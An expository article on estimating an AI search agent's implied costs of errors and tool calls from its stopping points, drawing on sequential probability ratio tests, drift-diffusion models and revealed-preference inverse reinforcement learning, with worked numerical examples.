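# Inferring an AI agent's costs of error, effort and delay from when it stops gathering evidence

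## How a decision to stop depends on the costs of error and delay

An AI agent is a language model running inside software, called a harness, that lets it act. Before it replies, it can repeatedly search the web, open documents, run code and read the results. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The agent's stopping point is the moment when it stops making tool calls and answers, which an observer can measure in tool calls, seconds or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Its stopping rule is whatever determines, from the history so far, whether it gathers more evidence or answers.

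For more than half a century, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied when people, monkeys and rats stop gathering evidence and make a decision. Someone judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right can answer at once and risk a mistake, or keep watching and lose time. When they answer depends partly on how bad a mistake is compared with a wait, so researchers have used the timing of answers to estimate how people and animals weigh the two. AI agents seem a natural next subject, because there is a record of their tool use but not of their objectives.

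Suppose a user asks an agent a question with two possible answers, such as whether a firm signed a contract before a certain date. The agent searches a store of documents, and each document it finds favours one answer or the other. After each document, the agent can answer or search again. Commercial agents work in roughly this way. OpenAI's documentation describes reasoning models that search, analyse the results and decide whether to keep searching. Customers can adjust the reasoning level to change how deep the search goes and how long it takes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a larger system in which one agent plans the research and creates others that search in parallel.

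An outsider watching such an agent sees the calls in order, the retrieved text, the delays and the final answer. Sometimes the record omits the retrieved text. A tester who publishes as rhyannonjoy found, in *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, that OpenAI's interface lists each search call and, on request, the addresses of the pages consulted, so the observer has to open the pages to read them. The outsider does not see the reward used to train the model, or the probability the model assigns to each answer as it reads.

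Often an observer also can't see the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the budget, and either one can determine when the agent stops. OpenAI offers a setting that caps the number of tool calls in a deep research request, and recommends it as the main way to limit cost and delay. Anthropic's engineers wrote rules about effort into their prompts. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, one rule was that a simple fact check should take one agent and 3–10 tool calls. An observer who didn't know that rule could easily mistake a stop at the tenth call for a sign that the agent gives little weight to errors.

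### Speed against accuracy

When each piece of evidence is unreliable, waiting for more delays an answer but makes it more likely to be right. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it in insects, rodents and primates.

A close laboratory relative of document search appears in *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*. Rats watched a sequence of light flashes, each with a 75% chance of appearing on the side that held the reward, and could poke their nose into the left or right port whenever they liked. Over more than 514,000 trials, 32 rats chose correctly 75.8% of the time on average, with a median response time of 0.95 seconds. Most of them did better when they waited longer. (An observer who missed nothing would get 75% from a single flash, so the rats were probably not making full use of the later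 ones.)

The tradeoff between speed and accuracy makes both poor measures of ability. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy data* describes this problem in psychology. A weak reader who checks a lot can get the same score as a strong reader who checks little. Separating ability from caution requires a model of how evidence leads to a decision to stop.

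### Wald's test and the drift-diffusion model

The standard model began as wartime statistics. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, came across a decision problem that led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, the study of tests whose length depends on the data as they come in (Coleman, *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*). The central test is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) presented in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The statistician Barnard developed the theory independently, according to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006). Their paper, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, is the fullest account of how the test became a model of human choice.

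The test decides between two hypotheses. For each new observation $y_n$, one works out how probable it would be under each hypothesis, $p_1(y_n)$ and $p_2(y_n)$, and takes the ratio. Multiplying the ratios for all the observations so far gives the overall weight of evidence. Sampling continues while that product lies between a lower and an upper limit, and ends with a choice as soon as it crosses either one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum:

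$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \log\frac{p_1(y_n)}{p_2(y_n)}$$

The sum starts at zero and moves up or down with each observation. Sampling stops when the sum reaches a threshold, which psychologists also call a bound.

When the evidence is a set of equally strong documents, the sum reduces to counting. Suppose each document favours the right answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the two answers are equally likely at the start. A document for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a document for "no" divides them by 7/3. Opposing documents therefore cancel, and only the difference between the two counts matters. If "yes" leads by two, its odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845, whether the count is 2–0 or 12–10. Evidence quality is the strength of a single observation, here the factor of 7/3.

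Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The comparison includes tests that fix the number of observations beforehand and tests with more complicated stopping rules.

If the observations come faster and each carries less information, the jumpy sum becomes a continuous path. This limit is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists fit to response times. The accumulated evidence $x$ starts at zero and changes by

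$$dx = A\,dt + s\,dW$$

where $A$ is the drift, the average gain in evidence for the right answer per unit of time (evidence quality under another name), and $s\,dW$ is random noise of strength $s$. The decision comes when $x$ reaches $+z$ or $-z$. Bogacz and colleagues give the resulting error rate and mean decision time:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2Az/s^2}} \qquad \text{decision time} = \frac{z}{A}\tanh\!\left(\frac{Az}{s^2}\right)$$

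With drift, noise and threshold all equal to 1, the model errs 12% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average to decide. Doubling the threshold cuts errors to 1.8% but raises the average time to 1.93. Doubling the drift cuts errors by the same amount but lowers the time to 0.48. More caution and better evidence can therefore produce the same accuracy, but a researcher who measures both accuracy and decision time can tell them apart, because more caution lengthens decisions and better evidence shortens them.

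A measured response time also includes time not spent deciding, such as the time it takes to see the stimulus and move a hand. Bogacz and colleagues write response time as decision time plus a remainder, $T_0$. For a search agent, the remainder would include the search engine's delay, any queue at the server and the time it takes to write out the answer, so it makes sense to count calls as well as seconds.

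*An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* attributes drift both to the information in the stimulus and to how efficiently a person processes that information. By the same reasoning, the same document can give one language model strong evidence and another weak evidence.

In laboratory experiments, the path of $x$ is usually hidden. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, assume an analyst who sees only choices and their times. The observer of a search agent has more information, because the documents are on record and the observer can count the lead at every step. The count is accurate only to the extent that the agent reads each document the way the observer does, which the observer has to assume.

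Fudenberg and colleagues also proved that, in diffusion models, late answers are exactly as accurate as early ones if the threshold is constant, more accurate if it rises over time, and less accurate if it falls. In many experiments with people, late answers are less accurate. Letting the drift vary from trial to trial also produces this pattern, because most errors then come from hard trials, which take longer. If the experimenter cuts the process off at a moment unrelated to the evidence, late answers are more accurate than early ones. So a relation between length and accuracy in an agent's logs could come from its threshold, from a mixture of easy and hard questions, or from a limit in the harness.

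### The document example, worked forwards

If the agent with the 0.7 documents answers as soon as one side leads by $k$, how often is it right, and how many calls does it make?

Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem. A gambler starts with $n$ dollars, bets one dollar at a time with probability $p$ of winning each bet, and stops on reaching a target $T$ or running out of money. The agent is a gambler who starts with $k$, aims for $2k$ and wins a dollar whenever a document favours the right answer. Let $w_n$ be the chance of reaching the target from $n$ dollars, and let $q = 1-p$. After one bet the gambler has either $n+1$ or $n-1$, so

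$$w_n = p\,w_{n+1} + q\,w_{n-1}$$

Rearranging, as in Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, shows that each extra dollar improves the chance by $r = q/p$ times as much as the dollar before it. The chances therefore add up as a geometric series. Since $w_0 = 0$ and $w_T = 1$, the sum is $w_n = (1-r^n)/(1-r^T)$. Putting in $n = k$ and $T = 2k$ and cancelling the common factor gives the agent's accuracy:

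$$w = \frac{1}{1+r^k}, \qquad r = \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{3}{7}$$

For $k = 2$ this is $1/(1 + 9/49) = 0.845$, which is also the probability an agent with a lead of two should assign to its answer being correct. An agent that knows the quality of its evidence and stops at a fixed lead is right exactly as often as it should expect to be.

For the number of calls, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Gambler's Ruin*, prove that the mean number of bets is $(w_n T - n)/(p - q)$. With the agent's numbers that becomes

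$$\text{mean calls} = \frac{k(2w - 1)}{0.4}$$

There is a quick way to see why. Each document moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is $k$ in the right direction with probability $w$ and $k$ in the wrong direction otherwise, which averages $k(2w-1)$. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the number of steps. For $k = 2$ that is 2 × 0.690 / 0.4, or 3.45. (The formula equals $(k/0.4)\tanh(0.42k)$, the same form as the diffusion model's decision time.)

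Now let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and each call cost 0.04.

| Lead at which the agent answers | Accuracy | Mean calls | Mean cost of calls | Accuracy minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.45 | 0.138 | **0.707** |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.41 | 0.256 | 0.671 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.35 | 0.374 | 0.593 |

A lead of two is best. Raising the lead from one to two increases accuracy by 0.145 and the cost of calls by 0.098. Raising it from two to three increases accuracy by 0.082 and the cost of calls by 0.118, which is a net loss. Larger leads do worse still because accuracy can hardly rise any further. Guessing without searching would be worth 0.5.

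The numbers also illustrate Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem. An agent that always reads five documents and goes with the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The agent that waits for a lead of two is right slightly more often, and it reads only 3.45 documents on average because it stops early when the first ones agree.

At this cost per document, no rule does better than stopping at a lead of two, even one that does not use a fixed lead. Comparing the value of answering with the value of continuing at each point shows this. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* (Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget, 2016) uses the same method. At a lead of one, answering is worth 0.700, and continuing until the lead is two is worth 0.747 after subtracting the cost of the further calls, so the agent should continue. At a lead of two, answering is worth 0.845, and reading one more document before carrying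 on under the same rule is worth 0.822, so the agent should stop. At a lead of three or more, one further document cannot bring the lead below two, so reading it would add a cost of 0.04 without changing the expected chance of being right.

### What the best threshold depends on

Bogacz and colleagues write the general problem as minimising a weighted sum,

$$c_1 \times \text{decision time} + c_2 \times \text{error rate}$$

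Here $c_1$ is the sampling cost, what the agent loses by gathering one more piece of evidence or taking one more unit of time, and $c_2$ is the error cost, what it loses by answering wrongly. The best threshold depends only on the cost ratio, $c_1/c_2$. If a call cost 4 dollars and a wrong answer cost 100, the ratio would still be 0.04 and a lead of two would still be best. Stopping points therefore give much more direct evidence about the cost ratio than about either cost alone.

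In *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022) let the sampling cost include both explicit charges for evidence and opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the decision maker could be doing. Tajima and colleagues add the effort of gathering evidence. Some models drop the separate charge for time and assume that the decision maker maximises reward per unit of time over many trials. Waiting is then costly only because it postpones the next reward, and the best threshold depends on the gap between trials. A researcher who assumes the wrong criterion can fit the behaviour but infer the wrong costs.

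The best threshold also depends on how reliable the agent believes its evidence to be, and it does not simply rise or fall with reliability. Suppose a call costs 0.04 and only the probability that a document favours the right answer varies. At 0.52, the agent should guess without searching, because a call costs more than the evidence is worth. At 0.7, it should wait until one answer has two more documents in its favour than the other, and at 0.99 it should trust the first document. Two agents with identical costs will therefore both stop early if one thinks its sources are nearly worthless and the other thinks they are nearly infallible.

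Uncertainty about evidence quality also changes the shape of the stopping rule. A constant threshold is optimal when the agent knows that there are only two possibilities, knows how informative its evidence is and pays the same for each unit of time. Bhui (2019) explains in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* that, under these conditions, someone who has searched for a long time and still has evidence favouring neither possibility faces the same problem as at the start, and should be just as willing to continue.

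Suppose instead that on half of all questions each document favours the right answer with probability 0.7, and on the other half each is equally likely to favour the right or wrong answer. The agent cannot tell which kind of question it has. After twenty documents split ten against ten, the chance that the documents are informative has dropped from 50% to about 15%. More searching is no longer worth the effort and delay, so the agent should settle for less evidence than it would have demanded earlier. Its threshold for stopping falls even though its costs have not changed.

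### From stopping points back to objectives

Every calculation so far has predicted behaviour from costs. Someone watching an AI agent wants instead to infer what calls and errors cost the agent from its habit of stopping at a lead of two, and then to infer its goals from those costs. That inference needs four premises.

1. The agent accumulates evidence. What it reads adds up to a running balance between the possible answers. An agent that had settled on an answer from memory, and searched only to find something to cite, could leave a very similar log.
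2. The agent stops when the balance reaches a threshold. A cap on tool calls breaks this premise, and so does a line in the prompt asking for three to ten of them.
3. The threshold is optimal for some costs, given the agent's beliefs. A cost that would make the observed behaviour optimal is an implied cost, whether or not anything in the agent represents it. To work one out, the observer has to know or assume what the agent believes about its evidence, including how reliable it takes its documents to be.
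4. Those costs are the agent's objective. A model might stop at a lead of two because it weighs a wrong answer against the price of another search. It might also do so out of a habit copied from human researchers, or one that its training reward (the score that training pushed it to raise) happened to favour. The implied cost is the same in all of these cases, but only an agent that does the weighing has a reason to search longer when a wrong answer becomes more expensive.

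## Mathematical results on recovering costs from stopping points

The agent in the document example answers as soon as one side leads by two documents. An observer who sees this can work backwards to ask which costs would make this stopping rule the best one.

Raising the required lead from one to two adds 0.145 to the agent's accuracy and 2.45 calls to its average search. The extra accuracy is worth 0.145 times the error cost, and the extra calls cost 2.45 times the sampling cost. Waiting for a lead of two is therefore worthwhile only if the cost ratio is below 0.145/2.45, or 0.059. Raising the lead again, from two to three, would add 0.082 to accuracy and 2.96 calls. If that isn't worthwhile, the cost ratio must be above 0.082/2.96, or 0.028. So an agent that stops at a lead of two has an implied cost ratio between 0.028 and 0.059. (The ratio used in the forward calculation was 0.04.)

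It is enough to compare neighbouring leads, because each increase in the lead buys less accuracy per call than the one before. The same sums for other leads give these intervals:

| Lead at which the agent answers | Implied cost ratio | Implied cost of an error, in calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.059 to 0.200 | 5 to 17 |
| 2 | 0.028 to 0.059 | 17 to 36 |
| 3 | 0.014 to 0.028 | 36 to 73 |
| 4 | 0.007 to 0.014 | 73 to 152 |

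The calculation recovers only the ratio of the two costs, since the best lead depends on nothing else about them. It also gives an interval instead of a single value, because the lead can only rise by whole documents, so a range of cost ratios produces the same behaviour. For large leads, the top of the interval is about 7/3 times the bottom, and 7/3 is also the factor by which one document changes the odds. If each document were right only 60% of the time, that factor would be 1.5, so weaker evidence gives a finer reading of the costs. In the drift-diffusion model, where evidence arrives in infinitely small pieces, the interval shrinks to a point. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

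$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} = \frac{A^2/s^2}{2u + \sinh 2u}, \qquad u = \frac{Az}{s^2}$$

where $A$ is the drift, $s$ the noise and $z$ the threshold, as before. With all three equal to 1, the implied cost ratio is 0.178 per unit of time. Doubling the threshold lowers it to 0.032.

Changing the stakes can narrow the interval in the document example too. Suppose the observer raises the penalty for a wrong answer in small steps, and the agent starts waiting for a lead of three instead of two when the penalty reaches 1.44 times its original level. At that point the cost ratio must be 0.028, so the original ratio was 1.44 × 0.028 = 0.04. This works only if the agent's own error cost rises in proportion to the penalty the observer sets.

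All of these sums also assume that the observer knows how reliable the agent believes its documents to be.

### Inferring costs from answers alone

An observer who doesn't know the evidence quality can't calculate how accurate the agent would have been with a different stopping rule. But the agent may have used different rules in other settings, where the observer can see the results. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2023) uses this idea for inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating a decision maker's costs or rewards from its actions. Its method first tests whether any costs would make the behaviour optimal, whereas most earlier methods assume that the decision maker is optimal and then look for its costs.

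The agent in their model faces an unknown true state $x$, such as whether the firm signed the contract in time. It starts with prior probabilities $\pi_0(x)$, incurs a cost for each observation, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually stops with an answer $a$. It then incurs a stopping cost $s_m(x,a)$, which depends on the truth, the answer and the environment $m$. In the document example, the stopping cost is zero for a right answer and the error cost for a wrong one. Each environment has its own stopping costs, so a wrong answer might matter much more in one than in another. The evidence quality and the sampling costs must be the same in every environment.

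The observer needs to know the prior, the true state on each trial and the answer the agent chose. Over many trials, the states and answers give $p_m(a|x)$, the frequency with which the agent answers $a$ in environment $m$ when the true state is $x$. The observer doesn't need to know what evidence the agent saw, how reliable that evidence was, or when the agent stopped.

Candidate costs have to pass two tests. The test called *no improving action switches* (NIAS) checks the answers within each environment:

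$$\sum_x p_m(x|a)\,\big[s_m(x,a) - s_m(x,b)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for all answers } a, b \text{ and every } m$$

Here $p_m(x|a)$ is the probability that the truth is $x$ given that the agent answered $a$. If the agent would have done better on average by answering "no" every time it answered "yes", the costs fail the test.

The test called *no improving attention cycles* (NIAC) compares environments. (The 2020 version of the paper has "action" in place of "attention".) It uses the quantity

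$$E_m(n) = \sum_a \min_b \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,p_n(a|x)\,s_m(x,b)$$

This is the expected stopping cost in environment $m$ if the agent gathered evidence as it does in environment $n$, and the observer then replaced each of its answers with whichever answer was cheapest under the costs of $m$. For every cycle of environments $m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_l$ that returns to $m_1$, the test requires

$$\sum_{j=1}^{l} E_{m_j}(m_j) \le \sum_{j=1}^{l} E_{m_j}(m_{j+1})$$

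In words, passing the agent's ways of gathering evidence around a circle of environments must not lower the total cost of its errors.

The theorem is that an optimal stopping agent could have produced the data if and only if some combination of stopping costs passes both tests. The estimate is the set of all combinations that pass, and all of them explain the answers equally well. If the agent is optimal, its true costs are in this set.

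The test can compare total error costs alone, even though evidence also has a cost, because the evidence costs cancel. If the agent is optimal, the rule it uses in each environment has a total cost there, errors plus evidence, no higher than the rule it uses in the next environment would have. Adding these inequalities around the cycle of environments puts each rule's evidence cost once on each side. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives this argument and then extends it to an observer who sees the agent's answers instead of its beliefs. The answers contain less information than the beliefs, which makes a rule borrowed from another environment look worse than it is but leaves the agent's own rule looking the same, so an optimal agent still passes the test.

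The result goes back to *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014), which studies people for whom paying attention is costly. Its test covers sequential sampling because one can treat everything the agent reads before it stops as a single large observation with a single cost. The order and number of calls then don't matter, so the general theorem doesn't use stopping times, and researchers can apply the test to anything that gives answers, including neural networks and language models.

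Economists have a similar test for shoppers. If someone buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper, they must like the first at least as much. Their choices pass the test if the preferences inferred this way never form a contradictory cycle. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that NIAC is a special case of this older condition.

### Why one environment is not enough

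NIAC works by comparing environments, and Krishnamurthy notes that with only one, any cost of acquiring information fits the data. Two environments with the same stopping costs don't help, because the agent behaves identically in both. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy show that the observer could then conclude only that the agent's cost of gathering evidence is the same in both, not how large it is. The document example needed only one environment because the observer knew the quality of the evidence and could work out the results of rules the agent never used.

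How much do two environments reveal? Take two equally likely answers and suppose that the agent is equally accurate whichever is true. Let a mistake in either direction cost $L_1$ in one environment and $L_2$ in the other, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the agent's accuracies. NIAS then requires only that the agent be right at least half the time. NIAC reduces to

$$(L_1 - L_2)(w_1 - w_2) \ge 0$$

So the agent must be at least as accurate where errors cost more. If it stops at a lead of two in the first environment and three in the second, its accuracies are 84.5% and 92.7%, and any pair of error costs with $L_2$ larger than $L_1$ satisfies this condition. The agent's answers therefore show which error cost is larger, but not how large either one is.

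This is a weak test. If the observer has no independent information about which environment has higher stakes, every agent of this kind that is more accurate than chance will pass, because the observer can always find costs whose order matches the accuracies. Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about the general theorem, which loses specificity when both the stopping costs and the information costs are unknown. Even an agent that is indifferent to every outcome and has no information costs satisfies the inequalities. He rules out such trivial solutions by requiring the costs to satisfy the inequalities by a margin.

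An observer can learn more from the test when they know the error costs, as an experimenter does who pays for correct answers. If errors cost 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, the extra evidence that raised accuracy by 0.082 must have cost the agent between 0.082 and 0.164. If it had cost more, it would not have been worth gathering in the second environment, and if it had cost less, the agent should have gathered it in the first as well.

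### Adding the mean stopping time

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy get tighter results for sequential hypothesis testing, the problem Wald's test solves. Here every observation costs the same amount, and the observer also knows $C_m$, the mean stopping time in each environment. They set the cost of an observation to 1, so the estimated error costs are again ratios, here relative to the cost of one observation.

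NIAS stays as it was. In place of NIAC, the costs have to satisfy

$$\sum_{x,a} \pi_0(x)\,\big[p_n(a|x) - p_m(a|x)\big]\,s_m(x,a) + C_n - C_m \ge 0$$

for every pair of environments $m$ and $n$. That is, if the agent used its rule from $n$ in $m$, the total cost of errors and time would be no lower.

For the agent that uses leads of two and three, the mean stopping times differ by 2.96 calls and the accuracies by 0.082. Substituting these gives

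$$L_1 \le 36 \le L_2$$

The cost of an error is at most 36 calls in the low-stakes environment ($L_1$) and at least 36 in the high-stakes one ($L_2$). The answers alone showed only which cost was larger. An observer who knew the evidence quality could learn more, placing $L_1$ between 17 and 36 and $L_2$ between 36 and 73. The missing limits of 17 and 73 come from comparisons with leads of one and four, which this agent never used. A third environment in which it stopped at a lead of one would supply the lower limit of 17.

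So in these theorems, "optimal" means only that the agent's rule in each environment beats the rules it used in the other environments, not that it beats every possible rule. Suppose an error costs 25 calls in one environment and 50 in the other, so that the best leads are two and three. An agent that used leads of one and four would stop too early when the stakes were low and too late when they were high. It would still count as optimal, because each rule does better than the other in the environment where the agent uses it. An observer who concluded that the agent was weighing its costs correctly would be wrong in both environments.

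The theorem for hypothesis testing also assumes that the threshold stays constant over time. It further assumes that any evidence leading the agent to answer "yes" in one environment also makes "yes" the better answer under the error costs of the others. Without this second condition, the observer would have to consider what happens when the agent uses one environment's stopping rule in another but changes its answers.

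### Simulations and sample sizes

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tried the method on simulated agents whose costs they had set themselves. The 2020 version of the paper describes three environments, each with two equally likely states. The observations were random numbers with a variance of 2 and a mean of 1 in one state and −1 in the other. As multiples of the cost of one observation, the costs of the two kinds of error were 2 and 2.5 in the first environment, 4 and 3 in the second, and 6 and 6 in the third. From 100,000 trials, the method produced a set of possible costs that contained the true ones. The theorem guarantees this for an optimal agent with unlimited data, so the simulation mainly confirms that the calculation works with finite data.

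A second simulation had 100 environments, four possible states, 10 million trials and error costs drawn at random between 4 and 10. This time Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy wanted a single estimate, so they looked for costs that passed the tests by a wide margin, with a penalty for large values. The best estimate had a relative error of 0.042, measured as the Euclidean distance between the vectors of estimated and true costs, divided by the Euclidean length of the true vector. Guessing 7 for every cost, without looking at any behaviour, would give a relative error of about 0.24.

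The error of 0.042 is a best case, because the estimate depends on the strength of the penalty and this is the lowest error over a range of strengths. An outside observer doesn't know the true costs, so they couldn't tell which strength gives the lowest error. The simulated agents were also built to be optimal and met every assumption of the theorem.

The method needs many trials because it depends on small differences in accuracy. With 200 questions in each environment, an observer of the document agent would measure the 0.082 difference with a standard error of about 0.03. Within two standard errors of that difference, the dividing line of 36 calls could fall anywhere from 20 to 154. With 10,000 questions in each environment, the range would be about 32 to 40. An observer who can read the lead directly from the agent's search log avoids most of this problem.

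Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also bound the chance that the test is wrong about whether an agent is optimal. The bound depends on how much the observed answer frequencies would have to change to reverse the test's result, so if a tiny change would reverse it, even a large sample leaves much uncertainty.

The 2023 version adds real data on about 190,000 YouTube videos. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy treat viewers as agents who pay attention to a video and then decide how to respond, and they report that the estimated costs predict commenting behaviour accurately. This is some evidence that the model is useful for prediction, but it can't show that the method recovered the viewers' true costs, because nobody knows what those are.

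A different version of the theorem applies when the agent stops because it has found what it was looking for. For example, an agent searching several archives for a file stops when it finds the file, so its stopping point doesn't show how it weighs errors. The number of times it searches each archive is still informative, because an optimal searcher chooses the location with the highest ratio of chance of success to search cost. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy test whether the agent could have lowered its search costs in one environment by using its pattern of searches from another. They set the cost of searching one location to 1, so the test gives the costs of the other locations relative to that one.

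### Accuracy over time and the shape of the threshold

The calculations for the document agent and the theorem for hypothesis testing both assume a constant threshold. An observer can check this assumption by comparing the accuracy of early and late answers. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), the published version of Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's 2015 paper, proves that in a drift-diffusion model with a fixed drift and symmetric thresholds, accuracy falls with decision time if and only if the threshold falls over time.

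In the document example, an answer given at a lead of $k$ has odds of $(7/3)^k$ of being right, however many calls came before it. Suppose the agent requires a lead of three for its first nine calls and a lead of two from the tenth. Its answers will be right 92.7% of the time before the tenth call and 84.5% of the time from then on. The observer can infer the drop in the threshold from the drop in accuracy without seeing the documents.

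The diffusion version has the same form. If $p(t)$ is the accuracy of answers given at time $t$, and $z(t)$ is the threshold at that time, then

$$\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = e^{2A\,z(t)/s^2}$$

The logarithm of the odds of being right is proportional to the threshold, so a plot of it against time shows the threshold's shape.

However, the drift has to be the same on every trial, because mixing easy and hard questions also makes late answers less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if drift varies across trials according to a normal distribution centred on zero, accuracy falls over time under a constant threshold. For accuracy to stay level, the threshold would have to rise, eventually in proportion to the square root of time. A tester who wants to know how an AI agent's threshold changes over time would therefore do better to use questions of equal difficulty, for example by controlling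 the share of misleading documents.

Fudenberg and colleagues also show that an observer who knows the drift can recover the entire threshold. The odds of a correct answer at each moment give the threshold relative to the noise, and the mean decision time gives the noise itself, because the average distance the evidence travels must equal the drift multiplied by the average time. If the threshold is also optimal for an agent that has a constant cost per unit of time and doesn't know in advance how much better one option is than the other, the data determine that cost and how uncertain the agent was at the start. In their model the drift equals the difference in value between the two options, so knowing it also sets the units in which the observer measures the cost. If the observer knows the drift only up to an unknown multiplier, the model is no longer identified.

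## Mathematical results on what stopping points leave open

Similarly, an observer of the document agent can't infer its costs of calls and errors without knowing how reliable the agent thinks its documents are.

### When a belief looks like a cost

Two agents each gain 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Agent A loses 0.04 for each call and believes that a document favours the right answer 70% of the time. Agent B loses 0.02 for each call and believes the figure is 60%. Given A's belief, answering at a lead of two is best for any loss between 0.028 and 0.059 per call. Given B's belief, the range is 0.018 to 0.032, so both agents answer at a lead of two.

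If A and B work through the same questions and find the same documents, their logs will be identical, even though an error costs A as much as 25 calls and B as much as 50. An observer who assumed that B shared A's belief would conclude that B's cost per call is between 0.028 and 0.059, when it is actually 0.02.

B loses more from errors, relative to calls, but it expects each document to be less informative. By its estimate, waiting for a lead of three would take another 4.30 calls on average and raise its accuracy by 0.079. At 0.02 per call, those calls would cost 0.086, which is more than the added accuracy is worth to B.

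Other beliefs fit the same behaviour:

| Believed reliability of a document | Costs per call at which a lead of two is best | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.010 to 0.017 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.018 to 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 70% | 0.028 to 0.059 | 0.031 |
| 80% | 0.023 to 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.008 to 0.061 | 0.053 |

Every belief between 50% and 100% has a range like this, so a lead of two is consistent with all of them. It does rule out costs above about 0.073, which fall outside the range for every belief.

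The same ambiguity exists in continuous time. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) solves Wald's problem for a decision maker who watches a signal with drift $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$. The confidence at which the decision maker stops depends on the evidence and the costs only through $(\mu/\sigma)^2$ divided by the cost ratio, so doubling $\mu/\sigma$ and quadrupling the sampling cost leaves it unchanged.

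An observer who knows both the lead and the agent's confidence can work out how reliable the agent thinks each document is. At a lead of two, A is 84.5% confident in its answer and B is 69.2%. B's confidence is equivalent to odds of 9 to 4, so each document in the lead multiplied the odds by 1.5, as a 60% document does. The observer could ask the agent how sure it is, provided that its reports match the beliefs that govern when it stops.

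### Adding a price

An observer who doesn't trust those reports can change the cost of a call by a known amount, by charging a price or paying a subsidy for each call in the same units as the reward for a right answer. A will wait for a lead of three if the subsidy is above 0.012, because its total cost per call is then below 0.028. It will settle for a lead of one if the price is above 0.019, because its total cost per call is then above 0.059. B makes the same two changes at a subsidy of 0.002 and a price of 0.012.

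The gap between an agent's two switching prices is the width of its range in the table, which is 0.031 for A and 0.014 for B. The agent's own cost doesn't affect the gap, because it moves both switching prices by the same amount. The observer can therefore work out the agent's belief from the gap, and then its cost. For example, an agent that believes its documents are right 70% of the time switches from two documents to one when its total cost reaches 0.059. If it switches at a price of 0.019, its own cost is the remaining 0.04.

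The gap grows with believed reliability up to about 86% and then shrinks, so a gap of 0.031 would also fit an agent that thinks its documents are right 96% of the time and loses about 0.014 per call. A third switching price distinguishes this agent from A. The price at which A moves from a lead of four to three is 0.014 below the price at which it moves from three to two, while for the agent with the 96% belief the difference is only 0.0015.

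The method also requires knowing the error cost in the same units as the price. If B's errors cost it 2.24 instead of 1, its gap would be the same as A's. A third switching price would then hardly help, because successive gaps shrink by a factor of 2.23 for A and 2.22 for B. Raising the penalty for errors by a known amount as well would work better. For each unit of extra penalty, the price at which the agent moves from two to one rises by 0.059 for A and 0.032 for B, whatever their original error costs.

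*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a similar method. An agent earns a score for curing a patient and chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability that the variable equals 1 and notes where the agent changes treatment. At that point the agent must expect the same score from both treatments, which gives an equation for its estimates of how well they work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mentions tennis servers as a real case, in which an analyst who knows what the players want can infer what they believe. In both examples the analyst knows the reward from the start, whereas an analyst using the price method has to infer a belief and a cost together.

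All of this assumes that the agent optimises at every price and treats a charge of 0.01 as exactly one hundredth of a right answer. The price also mustn't change the agent's beliefs, as it would if the agent assumed that more expensive documents were better. A and B differ only by shifts of about 0.01 in price, which would be hard to locate in an agent whose stopping lead varies from one question to the next. Experiments would be needed to show whether AI agents respond to stated prices this precisely.

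### Fees, seconds and tokens

A search can cost money, take time and add text for the model to read, and knowing that a call costs A 0.04 doesn't tell us how much each of these contributes. Barendregt and colleagues' equation for the value of taking another observation adds the charge for evidence to the opportunity cost of time, so only the total affects the threshold. Someone who pays a lot for evidence and has nothing else to do will stop at the same point as someone who gets evidence free but has valuable work waiting, if the totals are equal.

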